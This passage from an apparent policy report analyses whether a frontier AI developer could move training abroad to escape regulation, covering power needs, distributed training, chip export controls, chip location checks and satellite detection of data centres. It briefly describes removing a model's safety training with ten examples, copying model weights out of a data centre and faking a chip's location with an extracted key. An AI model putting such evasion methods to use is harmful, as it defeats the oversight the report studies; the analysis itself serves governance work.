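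Cambridge did not think so, because nobody could find or build that many hidden sites so fast. The more likely explanation is how it collects the data. Most miners join a pool, which combines its members' computing power and shares the rewards, and the pool's operator can see the internet address each member connects from. Cambridge estimates each country's share from the addresses that a few large pools report. But if a miner connects through a virtual private network or another relay, the operator sees the relay's address instead. Ireland and Germany had noticeable shares of world mining on this measure, although Cambridge knew of no significant mining in either.

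So many Chinese miners had probably never left. They seem to have hidden behind foreign relays while the ban was new, then switched to Chinese ones when they felt safer. They had reason to switch because a distant relay slows the connection, and a slow miner loses some of its rewards. The combined share of Ireland and Germany fell from about 9 percent in August to 5 percent in January, which fits this account.

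The uncertainty affects only where the miners were. Analysts calculate total hashrate from the network's own output, which relays can't disguise, so the collapse in June and the later recovery were real. But some of the growth the map showed abroad in July and August may have been machines still in China. Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024) note in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* that Cambridge's map ends in January 2022, and they assume a Chinese share of 15 percent for later years.

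China's ban on crypto mining suggests that heavy equipment can be hard to police. China had inspectors, police and a state-controlled grid, yet it still seems to have missed mining on its territory that made up about a fifth of the world's total. The miners who stayed used off-grid electricity and scattered their machines over many small sites. An AI developer could do the same only if it could train a frontier model with off-grid power and scattered machines.

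### Comparing a mining farm with a training site

A fair comparison of the two industries has to include cooling. Epoch assumes that an Amazon site needs about 1.2 times its IT power at peak, which brings New Carlisle to roughly 1,244 MW. Epoch normally assumes 1.4 times for operators outside the biggest cloud companies.

| Site or event | Electrical power |
|---|---|
| Largest mining farm in Kazakhstan | 180 MW |
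| Farms shut in the February 2022 raids | 202 MW |
| New Carlisle, with cooling | about 1,244 MW |
| Rise in Kazakhstan's national demand, 2020 to 2021 | 1,500 MW |
| Colossus 2, with cooling | about 1,740 MW |

The New Carlisle data centre could draw as much power as seven of the largest Kazakh crypto-mining farms. At full capacity, it would have added more than four-fifths as much demand as Kazakhstan gained in the year that rising demand overwhelmed its grid. Colossus 2 would have added more than that year's entire increase. Data centres usually run at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so the normal load would be lower, but a country like Kazakhstan would still have needed new power stations to supply a project of this size.

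Larger economies could power a 3.3-gigawatt site. Epoch calculated in 2025 that one would use about 2.5 percent of Japan's electricity generation, 5 percent of France's and 9 percent of Britain's. A project that needed only 100 or 200 MW could choose from many more countries. Kazakhstan, for example, had a crypto-mining farm of that size.

The raids in Kazakhstan came about nine months after China's announcement. If a host state changed its mind that quickly, a developer building a gigawatt site from nothing would probably not have finished it. But a training run may take only about three months, so a developer with a site already built could finish a model before the state changed its mind.

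### Why mining was easier to move

Mining machines work independently. A farm with half its machines still on a truck earns half its normal income, and a single machine in a flat can earn something by joining a pool. The Chinese miners could therefore split up and go wherever there was room. The chips in a training run, however, have to exchange results every few seconds, and a developer with a tenth of the chips used for a frontier model has to accept a weaker model or wait about ten times as long.

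The miners also didn't need special buildings. Many machines ran in shipping containers, and investors in southern Kazakhstan put a farm in a former textile factory, where they paid a cheap electricity rate meant for making clothes. A modern rack of AI chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, and needs pipes to carry liquid coolant to the chips. A factory could be converted to house such racks, but the work would take more than a week.

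An interruption cost a crypto miner only the income from the lost hours. AI training also tolerates short stops fairly well, because developers save copies of the partly trained model and can restart from the latest one. Some operators agree to cut their electricity use 1 to 5 percent of the time, when grid demand is highest. A stop of several months is harder to tolerate, because idle machines are expensive and competitors grow quickly.

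Ibañez and colleagues add an economic reason why bans tend to push mining elsewhere. The network pays out the same amount of new bitcoin however many machines take part, so when China switched its miners off, every miner abroad began to earn more. That made it worth finding space for the idle Chinese machines. AI developers don't share a fixed payout like this, although one might gain customers if its rivals had to stop.

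Crypto miners needed no export licence to truck their machines into Kazakhstan, but the most capable AI chips need one to leave the United States. Training, like mining, doesn't have to be done near users, though. According to Fortune (2025), a company streaming video or trading shares loses money when its data centre is far from its users, but a training run lasts days or weeks and doesn't need quick replies. Developers can therefore train models thousands of miles away, wherever power and land are cheap. This is partly why data centres are booming in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

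### Building the next site abroad

A developer can leave its old computers where they are and train its next model at a site in another country, which avoids the cost of dismantling a working data centre. It may not even need to build the new site if it can rent one. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic signed a contract for all the computing capacity of an older SpaceXAI site in Memphis, which has 340 MW of IT power.

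Some foreign sites are already large enough for this. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes one in Johor with 473 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 584,000 H100 chips, which is more than four times the power of the largest run on Poleg's chart. It took from June 2023 to October 2026 to reach that size and cost about $17.9 billion. A developer would have to persuade the owner to take the chips off their current work, and couldn't expect to find spare capacity for a record run at short notice. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company renting less than $30 million of chips has almost no wait, while one that needs a very large new data centre waits two to three years.

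The best statistical evidence on whether stricter rules at home would make developers build data centres abroad comes from a different kind of law, restrictions on sending personal data to other countries. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) counted new data centres in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. It compared the 71 countries that had adopted rules at least as strict as the EU's with those that had not yet done so or never did.

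These laws did not drive data centres away. In the half of the countries whose industries sell most directly to consumers, about 1.3 more data centres opened each year after the law changed, an increase of roughly a third. The other half showed no measurable effect, and the average effect across all countries was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Openings in neighbouring countries didn't change, so the new sites had apparently not been diverted from there.

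That result makes sense for a rule that depends on where a company's customers are. A company that wants to handle Germans' data has a reason to do it in Germany or somewhere with similar protections, so a stricter law can attract data centres. A limit on training would do the opposite, because the developer could escape it by training elsewhere and might still be able to sell the finished model at home. Kässi and Lehdonvirta also think companies are unlikely to move data centres to distant regions, because the centres need to be close to their users. Training doesn't need to be near users, so their study gives little reason to think it would stay put.

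According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, companies choosing a site for a data centre care most about how soon it can get electricity, and less about energy prices and tax breaks. If that is right, a developer would seldom move abroad because a safety rule cost it some money, but it might if the rule held up a permit for a year. The low tax rates that Human Progress recommended in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates would also matter less than a quick connection to the grid.

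The owner of Colossus 2 kept the computers in Tennessee but put the gas turbines that power the site just across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch thinks this may have been to get approval faster.

Plans for large data centres are becoming less concentrated in North America. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the region had 64 percent of the power planned for proposed sites above 100 MW in the first half of 2026, down from 80 percent in 2025. The share in Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14 to 21 percent. Many proposed sites are never built, and nothing in the count suggests that regulation caused the shift. But if companies do build these sites, a developer that wants to leave in 2028 will have more places to rent than it has today.

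Size therefore makes a developer's existing computers hard to move but has much less effect on where the developer puts new ones. If a home state relied on size alone, a developer could keep serving customers from its old site while moving its training to Malaysia.

### Training one model at many sites

Developers can also avoid building one enormous site by using distributed training, in which computers at several sites train the same model over a network. Usually, each site has a full copy of the model and a different share of the training data, which it uses to calculate how the weights should change. The sites then combine their results, all make the same change, and go on to the next batch of data.

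Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a hypothetical training run far larger than any so far. The run would use 10 gigawatts of computers divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power station with 300 to 800 MW to spare. A dedicated 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre would connect the sites. The model would have 72 trillion weights, and training would take about 100 days.

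The run would take about 1.8 million steps, so each step could last just under five seconds. Epoch wanted the sites to spend no more than a quarter of a second of that exchanging results, so that the run would take at most 5 percent longer than at a single site. The exchange time has two parts:

time per exchange ≈ (length of the ring × delay per kilometre) + (bits to send ÷ capacity of the link)

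Light in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a trip round the ring takes 0.024 seconds. A site has to send 16 bits for each of the 72 trillion weights, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. This takes 0.19 seconds over a link that carries 6 × 10¹⁵ bits a second. The total is about 0.22 seconds, just inside the limit.

The transfer time depends almost entirely on the volume of data and hardly at all on distance. The links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. On land, Epoch estimates that the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, which together would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centres.

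Training across an ocean is harder. If two of the sites had only a cable like MAREA between them, each exchange would take almost six seconds, longer than the computing itself, and the run could take more than twice as long. A smaller model with two trillion weights, about the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, could exchange its results over the same cable in about 0.16 seconds. But the developer would need the cable's whole capacity, and the cable's owner would certainly notice.

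Developers can reduce the traffic by letting sites work alone for longer between exchanges, as INTELLECT-1 did with a far smaller model. They also now spend a lot of their computing on having a model attempt problems and learn from the results. Sites can generate those attempts separately with less need to synchronize, which makes it easier to spread training across them.

Companies have started to split training runs across locations. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights at two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch still expects developers to prefer one big campus while they can get the power for it, and to spread out mainly for runs above 10 gigawatts. Splitting a run adds links that can fail, and each site needs its own permits and skilled workers.

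A developer trying to escape regulation might be more willing to accept these drawbacks. Each of ten 100 MW sites would be smaller than the big mining farm in Kazakhstan and harder to find than the New Carlisle site. But the developer would need a landlord or building permit for each one, and a very fast private network to connect them. The scattered Chinese miners never needed such a network.

### Spreading a run over several countries

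If a developer split a training run across sites in different countries, the project would depend on more governments, since each could switch off the site on its own territory. Each government could therefore interrupt the run, but could not stop it alone.

In Epoch's example, the average site has about 4 percent of the computers. If a government closed one site on the first day and the others carried on, a 100-day run would take four or five days longer. If three countries each had a third of the computers and one pulled out at the start, the run would take about 150 days, or about 125 if it pulled out halfway through. The developer would also lose some time restarting from a saved copy and reconnecting the remaining sites, but a home state that persuaded one of the three hosts to act would delay the run only by weeks.

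Spreading the run across several hosts makes it easier for the home state to find the project and the people responsible, but harder to shut the project down in time. More landlords, electricity companies and officials would have dealt with the project, and any of them might talk. A host friendly to the home state could also seize records that identified the owners. Whether spreading out helps the developer depends mostly on how many of the hosts would cooperate with the home state. If all of them would, the developer gains little. If one large host refuses, the run can probably continue there, more slowly.

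Host governments might also want the model for themselves. In the usual method of training across several sites, each site holds a complete copy of the model, so a government that raided one could keep the unfinished frontier model and continue training it. The developer could prevent this by giving each country only some of the model's layers. Data would then have to pass through every country at every training step, and any one of them could halt the run until the developer loaded the missing layers elsewhere.

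## Export controls on chips and trained models

A developer that trains its next model in Malaysia, or across three countries at once, still needs advanced chips, and almost all of those depend on American technology. The United States could therefore refuse to supply chips to a project that had already relocated. This would eventually hurt the project, but the developer might finish its model first.

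### How US rules follow a chip abroad

US export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad, even to a company's own building. They also cover re-exports, which move an item from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which the item stays in the same foreign country but changes user or purpose.

Suppose a developer buys 50,000 NVIDIA chips and lawfully installs them in Johor, Malaysia. Shipping them later to Indonesia would be a re-export, and selling them to another company in Malaysia would be an in-country transfer. Whether either step needs a licence depends on the type of chip, the destination and the user, and the Commerce Department can change the rules on each. But continuing to run the chips in Johor is not a new export or transfer, so the developer can do so unless the original licence set conditions on their use.

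The controls also cover some goods that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US can regulate a chip made in a foreign factory if the factory relied on listed US technology, software or machinery, and if the chip, its destination or its buyer is in a category the rule names. In 2020 the US used a version of this rule against Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which made Huawei's best processors, stopped taking Huawei's orders that May and stopped shipping its chips from Taiwan to China in September.

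### Why changing nationality does not help

karimalmansour, in *The Global Compute Cartel*, compares chip controls with investment treaties, which usually define an investor by its place of incorporation. An energy company can route a project through a Dutch or Luxembourg holding company and so gain the protection of a treaty that its own country never signed. Lawyers call this treaty shopping. It doesn't work for chips, because export controls depend on where the technology came from. NVIDIA could transfer its designs to a company in Singapore, Abu Dhabi or Zurich, and the US would still treat them as American technology.

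That argument is about companies that design chips, but it applies at least as well to their customers. A fund can escape some of New York's rules by reincorporating in the Cayman Islands, but a developer that reincorporates in Singapore still has to order its chips from a Californian designer. That designer uses American design software, and its manufacturer in Taiwan uses American machines.

The reach of US export controls depends on foreign chipmakers' need for American technology as well as on legal authority. TSMC had good reason to obey in 2020 because it could not have run its factories for long without American equipment, spare parts and software. If a foreign chip industry could do without these, the US would struggle to enforce its rule. karimalmansour expects heavy use of the controls to encourage alternatives to American technology, though only over many years.

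### The few countries that could cut off supply

An AI chip is a package of several parts. A piece of silicon called the logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it supply the data. Both sit on a densely wired base. Only a few companies can make each part.

| What the chip needs | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Design | NVIDIA, AMD | United States |
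| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys | United States |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| The most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

In *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper on international agreements to limit AI, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and that no other company can package them at a comparable scale or with as few failures. They conclude that governments could, in the worst case, halt all production of new AI chips. They also think a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

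These suppliers give their governments different degrees of power over a relocated project. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's sales, chip output would suffer over the following years, but the developer's next chip delivery would still arrive. Taiwan or South Korea could act faster, but TSMC and the memory makers sell mainly to chip designers such as NVIDIA. To target one developer, the two governments would have to make those designers refuse to supply it. The United States can do this directly because the biggest designers are American.

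A home state outside this group has much less reach. If a developer left Britain for the Gulf to avoid a safety law, Britain could not stop its chip deliveries without American help. Some of NVIDIA's AI servers use processor designs from Arm, a British company, but these are a minor part of the system. British ministers would have to ask the US government to treat a breach of British law as a reason to refuse chips, and it might prefer to allow the sale.

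### How long the installed chips stay useful

A refusal to sell prevents the developer from adding chips or replacing broken ones, but chips break fairly slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 percent of its chips a year. The true loss was probably lower, because a restart clears some faults. At 9 percent a year, a developer with no spares would still have three-quarters of its chips after three years.

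Competition would make the cluster obsolete sooner. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI found. If that continued, a cluster that matched the record on the day of the cut-off would fall behind as follows, with *t* in months:

share of the record = 2^(−t/7)

The cluster would have 74 percent of the record capacity after three months, 30 percent after a year and 9 percent after two years. But a developer does not need a whole record-sized site for one training run. The largest run on Poleg's chart drew about a twelfth of the IT power of Colossus 2. If the largest run kept using a twelfth of the largest site's power, a cluster that started at record size could match it for about 25 months.

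Epoch projects a training run using 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2027, which implies a shorter period because Colossus 2 has only about 1.1 million. At the implied growth rate, the largest runs would outgrow Colossus 2 around mid-2027. A developer with a record-sized site might therefore stay at the frontier for six months to two years after a cut-off, long enough to finish at least one three-month training run.

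The Chinese developer DeepSeek has shown that a cluster of chips can stay useful after the supply of new ones stops. It trained the models behind its R1 system on about 2,000 H800s, an NVIDIA chip made for the Chinese market. The US stopped sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. DeepSeek released R1 15 months later, in January 2025, and it rivalled leading American models of the time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) takes R1 as evidence that export controls alone cannot prevent the development of highly capable models. R1 is also evidence that a cut-off may take more than 15 months to work.

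If models become dangerous above a fixed level of ability, old chips remain useful for even longer. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A developer that lost 9 percent of its chips each year could still do about 1.8 times as much with the rest as it did the year before. Its models would keep getting more capable, even as it fell behind its competitors.

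A cut-off is much more useful before the chips arrive. Builders of a large site usually add computers over many months, so a government that acted halfway through could leave the developer with half a cluster. Offline licensing, which Koopmanschap and Barten list among the possible controls, would also give governments some control after the chips arrive. A chip would work only while it held a valid licence, which its owner would have to renew from time to time, so a government could shut down a distant cluster by refusing to renew its licences. But this would need chips designed for the purpose, and the developer would try to tamper with them.

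### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

The US has limited Chinese companies' access to AI chips since 2022, but they have still obtained a lot of computing power, some of it through smuggled chips. Gomes cites a US case against a network that moved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

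At Epoch's rough price of $30 billion for a gigawatt of computers, $2.5 billion would buy about 83 MW, not far short of the largest training run on Poleg's chart. This comparison overstates what the smugglers could do, because servers scattered among many buyers cannot easily train one model. Even so, Woodruff's argument that nobody could smuggle millions of chips is less reassuring if a dangerous project needs only a hundred thousand.

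The owners of many chips are also hard to identify. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. NVIDIA or a customs office may know who has some of these chips, but a project with 100,000 of them would account for only about 3 percent of the 3.4 million.

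Renting chips abroad is easier than smuggling them, since they never have to enter China. A Chinese developer can pay for computers in Malaysia and send them work over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the computing power China can rent abroad at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is close to the capacity of Colossus 2.

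Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required foreign data centres to have a licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). An H100 scores roughly 15,800 points on the scale that US export rules use, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

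That limit is low enough to stop a frontier training run, but it applies only to Chinese customers. An American or British developer that moved to Singapore could rent as much computing power as it liked until Washington extended the rule. The rule also makes a company's nationality matter again, because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A Chinese developer could try to appear Singaporean, or follow Binance and claim to have no headquarters. The company renting out the computers would then have to work out who the customer really was.

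NVIDIA has also begun to put pressure on "neoclouds", companies that buy its chips and rent them out. Faisal reports that it now asks them for lists of their customers before allocating any chips, and that it can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November NVIDIA said it would apply the new rental rules worldwide and make neoclouds outside the US use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates where chips are, partly from the delay in their signals. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is a small number for a company that sold about 4.5 million in 2025.

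Washington also allows case-by-case sales to China of NVIDIA's H200 chips, which are one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Sales on that scale now look unlikely, since NVIDIA has stopped selling licensed H200s there. But a relocated developer could reasonably hope that a later administration would reverse a ban.

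### Chinese chips as an alternative supply

China is the only country that could realistically supply a project without American permission, but it does not have enough chips for its own developers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 of NVIDIA's H100s. NVIDIA's own output for the year is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of an H100, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2022.

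Huawei's main shortage is memory. It has relied partly on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of NVIDIA's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as the whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of NVIDIA's.

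Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much computing these chips can provide at one site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units, which indicate how much power the computers inside can use. They found four buildings suitable for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 MW, and signs that three were running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate the chips inside, assuming that chips take four months to go from sale to use.

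They estimate that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90 percent interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. At the central estimate, Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China and has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Horinger has a small share of Colossus 2's computing power, but about four-fifths of what xAI used to train Grok 4. A project with a similar site could probably repeat that 2025 run, although it would take somewhat longer and cost more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost at $6.4 billion and the power of the running buildings at 170 MW. For each unit of computing, that is about 65 percent more money and power than at New Carlisle. Epoch expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than 6 percent of what it projects the largest run will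 need by then.

A developer outside China may not be able to buy these chips. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell them worldwide because it could not meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). For the next few years, a developer that wanted to replace NVIDIA's chips with Huawei's would probably have to move to China or rent computers there.

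### Bills on location checks and remote access

In early December 2026 Congress was close to tightening the controls. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills on 3 December for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. The final text had not appeared as of 4 December.

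The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which would give the November rental rule firmer backing. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines and give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching controls. It would affect ASML and Tokyo Electron most, and ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

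The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of checking whether chips exported from the United States have gone somewhere forbidden. The department could choose between methods such as electronic location checks and "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), who quotes this version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knew when the auditors were coming could move the evidence first.

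An electronic check measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a server in a known place. Because of the delay in optical fibre, about 5 microseconds per kilometre, the round trip sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance in km = round-trip time in microseconds ÷ 10

If the answer arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but can't speed up the signal. The weak point is the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted this key could fake the chip's location, for example by having a computer at the approved site answer for it.

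NVIDIA's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But NVIDIA representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing. NVIDIA has since required tracking from foreign neoclouds, which makes his account easier to believe.

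The bills are aimed mainly at China, so they would do little by themselves about an American developer that moved to a country with good relations with the US. Its chips would pass a location check because they would be where it had permission to put them. A reliable register of chips would still help the home state, which could see a large cluster forming before it was finished. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many small sites work as one.

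### Moving the finished model

A trained model with two trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, is a file of about 4 terabytes. It fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes less than an hour to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Copying it leaves the original in place, so the home state may not notice.

Whoever receives the file needs chips to run it, but not many. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 50 of them could hold the model, with a few more for the working data. That is less than a tenth of what a Chinese company can rent abroad without exceeding the November limit. Chip controls can restrict how many copies run at once, which matters if the owner wants to serve millions of customers or run a vast number of AI agents. But they can hardly prevent someone from running the model at all.

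Safeguards built into a model offer little protection once someone has its weights. Gomes cites experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20.

The United States has twice tried to control model weights through export law. The Biden administration's rule on keeping compute in the US also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. The June 2026 order against Anthropic went further in one respect by restricting foreigners' use of models that stayed on the company's own servers.

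China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that developers have already made public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

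The draft would make it harder for a Chinese developer to leave the country with its model. It sensibly distinguishes between selling access to a model and moving the model itself, because a government can still switch off a service that runs on its own territory. But it exempts public technology, so it would not cover some very capable models, because Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best.

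Both countries' laws can deter a large company whose executives and assets remain within reach. They are much less effective against an employee who copies the weights onto a drive, or owners who have already decided to leave. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre. One way would be to limit the speed of its outgoing connection. At a megabyte a second, a 4-terabyte model would take 46 days to leak, but the connection could still send users well over 100,000 words a second.

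Such security works against thieves because the developer wants to keep them out. A developer that planned to move abroad would control the connection and could raise the limit or carry the drives out of the building. To stop it, the home state would need its own inspectors or tamper-proof equipment in the data centre before training finished.

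## What power use reveals about a relocated project

BetonSports and Binance both advertised, so home states never had to search for them. Prosecutors had the names and websites, and spent years trying to get hold of the people and the money. A frontier developer that moved abroad openly would be just as easy to find, so detection matters mainly for secret projects.

A secret frontier training project would still use a great deal of electricity. Its computers would turn almost all of it into heat, which must be removed to keep the chips from overheating. The equipment needed to supply that much power and remove the heat is large enough to see in satellite images. Most sites also buy their power from a utility, which meters it.

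### Finding data centres in satellite images

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the institute's researchers usually find sites for its database by starting from a written clue, such as a news report or a permit, and then looking for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and noticed a large area of newly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it because they looked like Amazon's in Indiana. The researchers have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

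From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, with a big, flat, pale roof. Epoch tells the two apart by the equipment outside. A modern AI data centre usually has rows of cooling units with fans on top, a line of backup diesel generators and an electrical substation nearby, while a warehouse has lorries and loading bays.

The cooling units also show roughly how large the site is. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and the number of fans. It then calculates:

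IT power = (number of units × heat each can remove) ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity implied by a permit.

Permits are a useful check because diesel generators pollute the air and normally need a permit before they are installed. The application may list every generator and its capacity. If the site also has gas turbines, the documents often include blueprints and the owner's name. But local governments differ in what they publish, and a host state might publish nothing.

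Epoch estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. A site that it puts at 100 MW therefore probably has between 71 and 140 MW. The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, and the model doesn't work on them. The method is accurate enough to show whether a site could hold a frontier training run, but not to catch a developer that exceeded a power limit by 20 percent.

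Ordinary images show what builders have installed, and thermal images may show whether it is running. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images from space, released one of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company says differences in heat across the chillers and transformers show which parts of the site are active. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the company's second satellite photographed a Cuban oil refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced the first products refined there from Cuban crude. SatVu is describing its own product in both cases, but the Cuban example does at least show that a company can watch an industrial site without waiting for the host government to announce anything.

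Satellite images also help to check what a company or host state says about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A picture from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but a government that relied on the announcement would have misjudged the site's progress by about four months.

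### How many sites analysts have located

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch had located the data centres holding about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had traced many more of the chips, 15.7 million, to an owner.

The 15 percent was already out of date. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch giving that figure for November 2025, when its database was new. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 44 percent of global AI computing capacity by September 2026, across 86 sites, and 46 percent by 3 December. The latest estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

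A site can be missing from the database without being hard to find. Epoch gives priority to large sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out any that opened before 2024. It has roughly tripled its coverage in thirteen months using commercial images and public records, so an intelligence agency with its own satellites and informants could presumably find much more. But Epoch warns that data centres below 100 MW, which it is most likely to miss, could together hold a significant share of the world's AI computing power.

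Coverage is also much thinner in some countries. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that maps Epoch's data, shows only three of the 86 sites in China and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources. The owners of a relocated project could choose a country with few public records, so coverage there matters more than the world average. But a large site can be visible even without such records. Cottier and Bye were able to estimate the size of Huawei's Horinger site from its cooling units.

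### The smallest site a satellite can find

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A 10 MW data centre stands out because it occupies only about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling equipment, which buildings that small rarely have. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Data centres of around 1 MW are harder to distinguish because they more often use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels.

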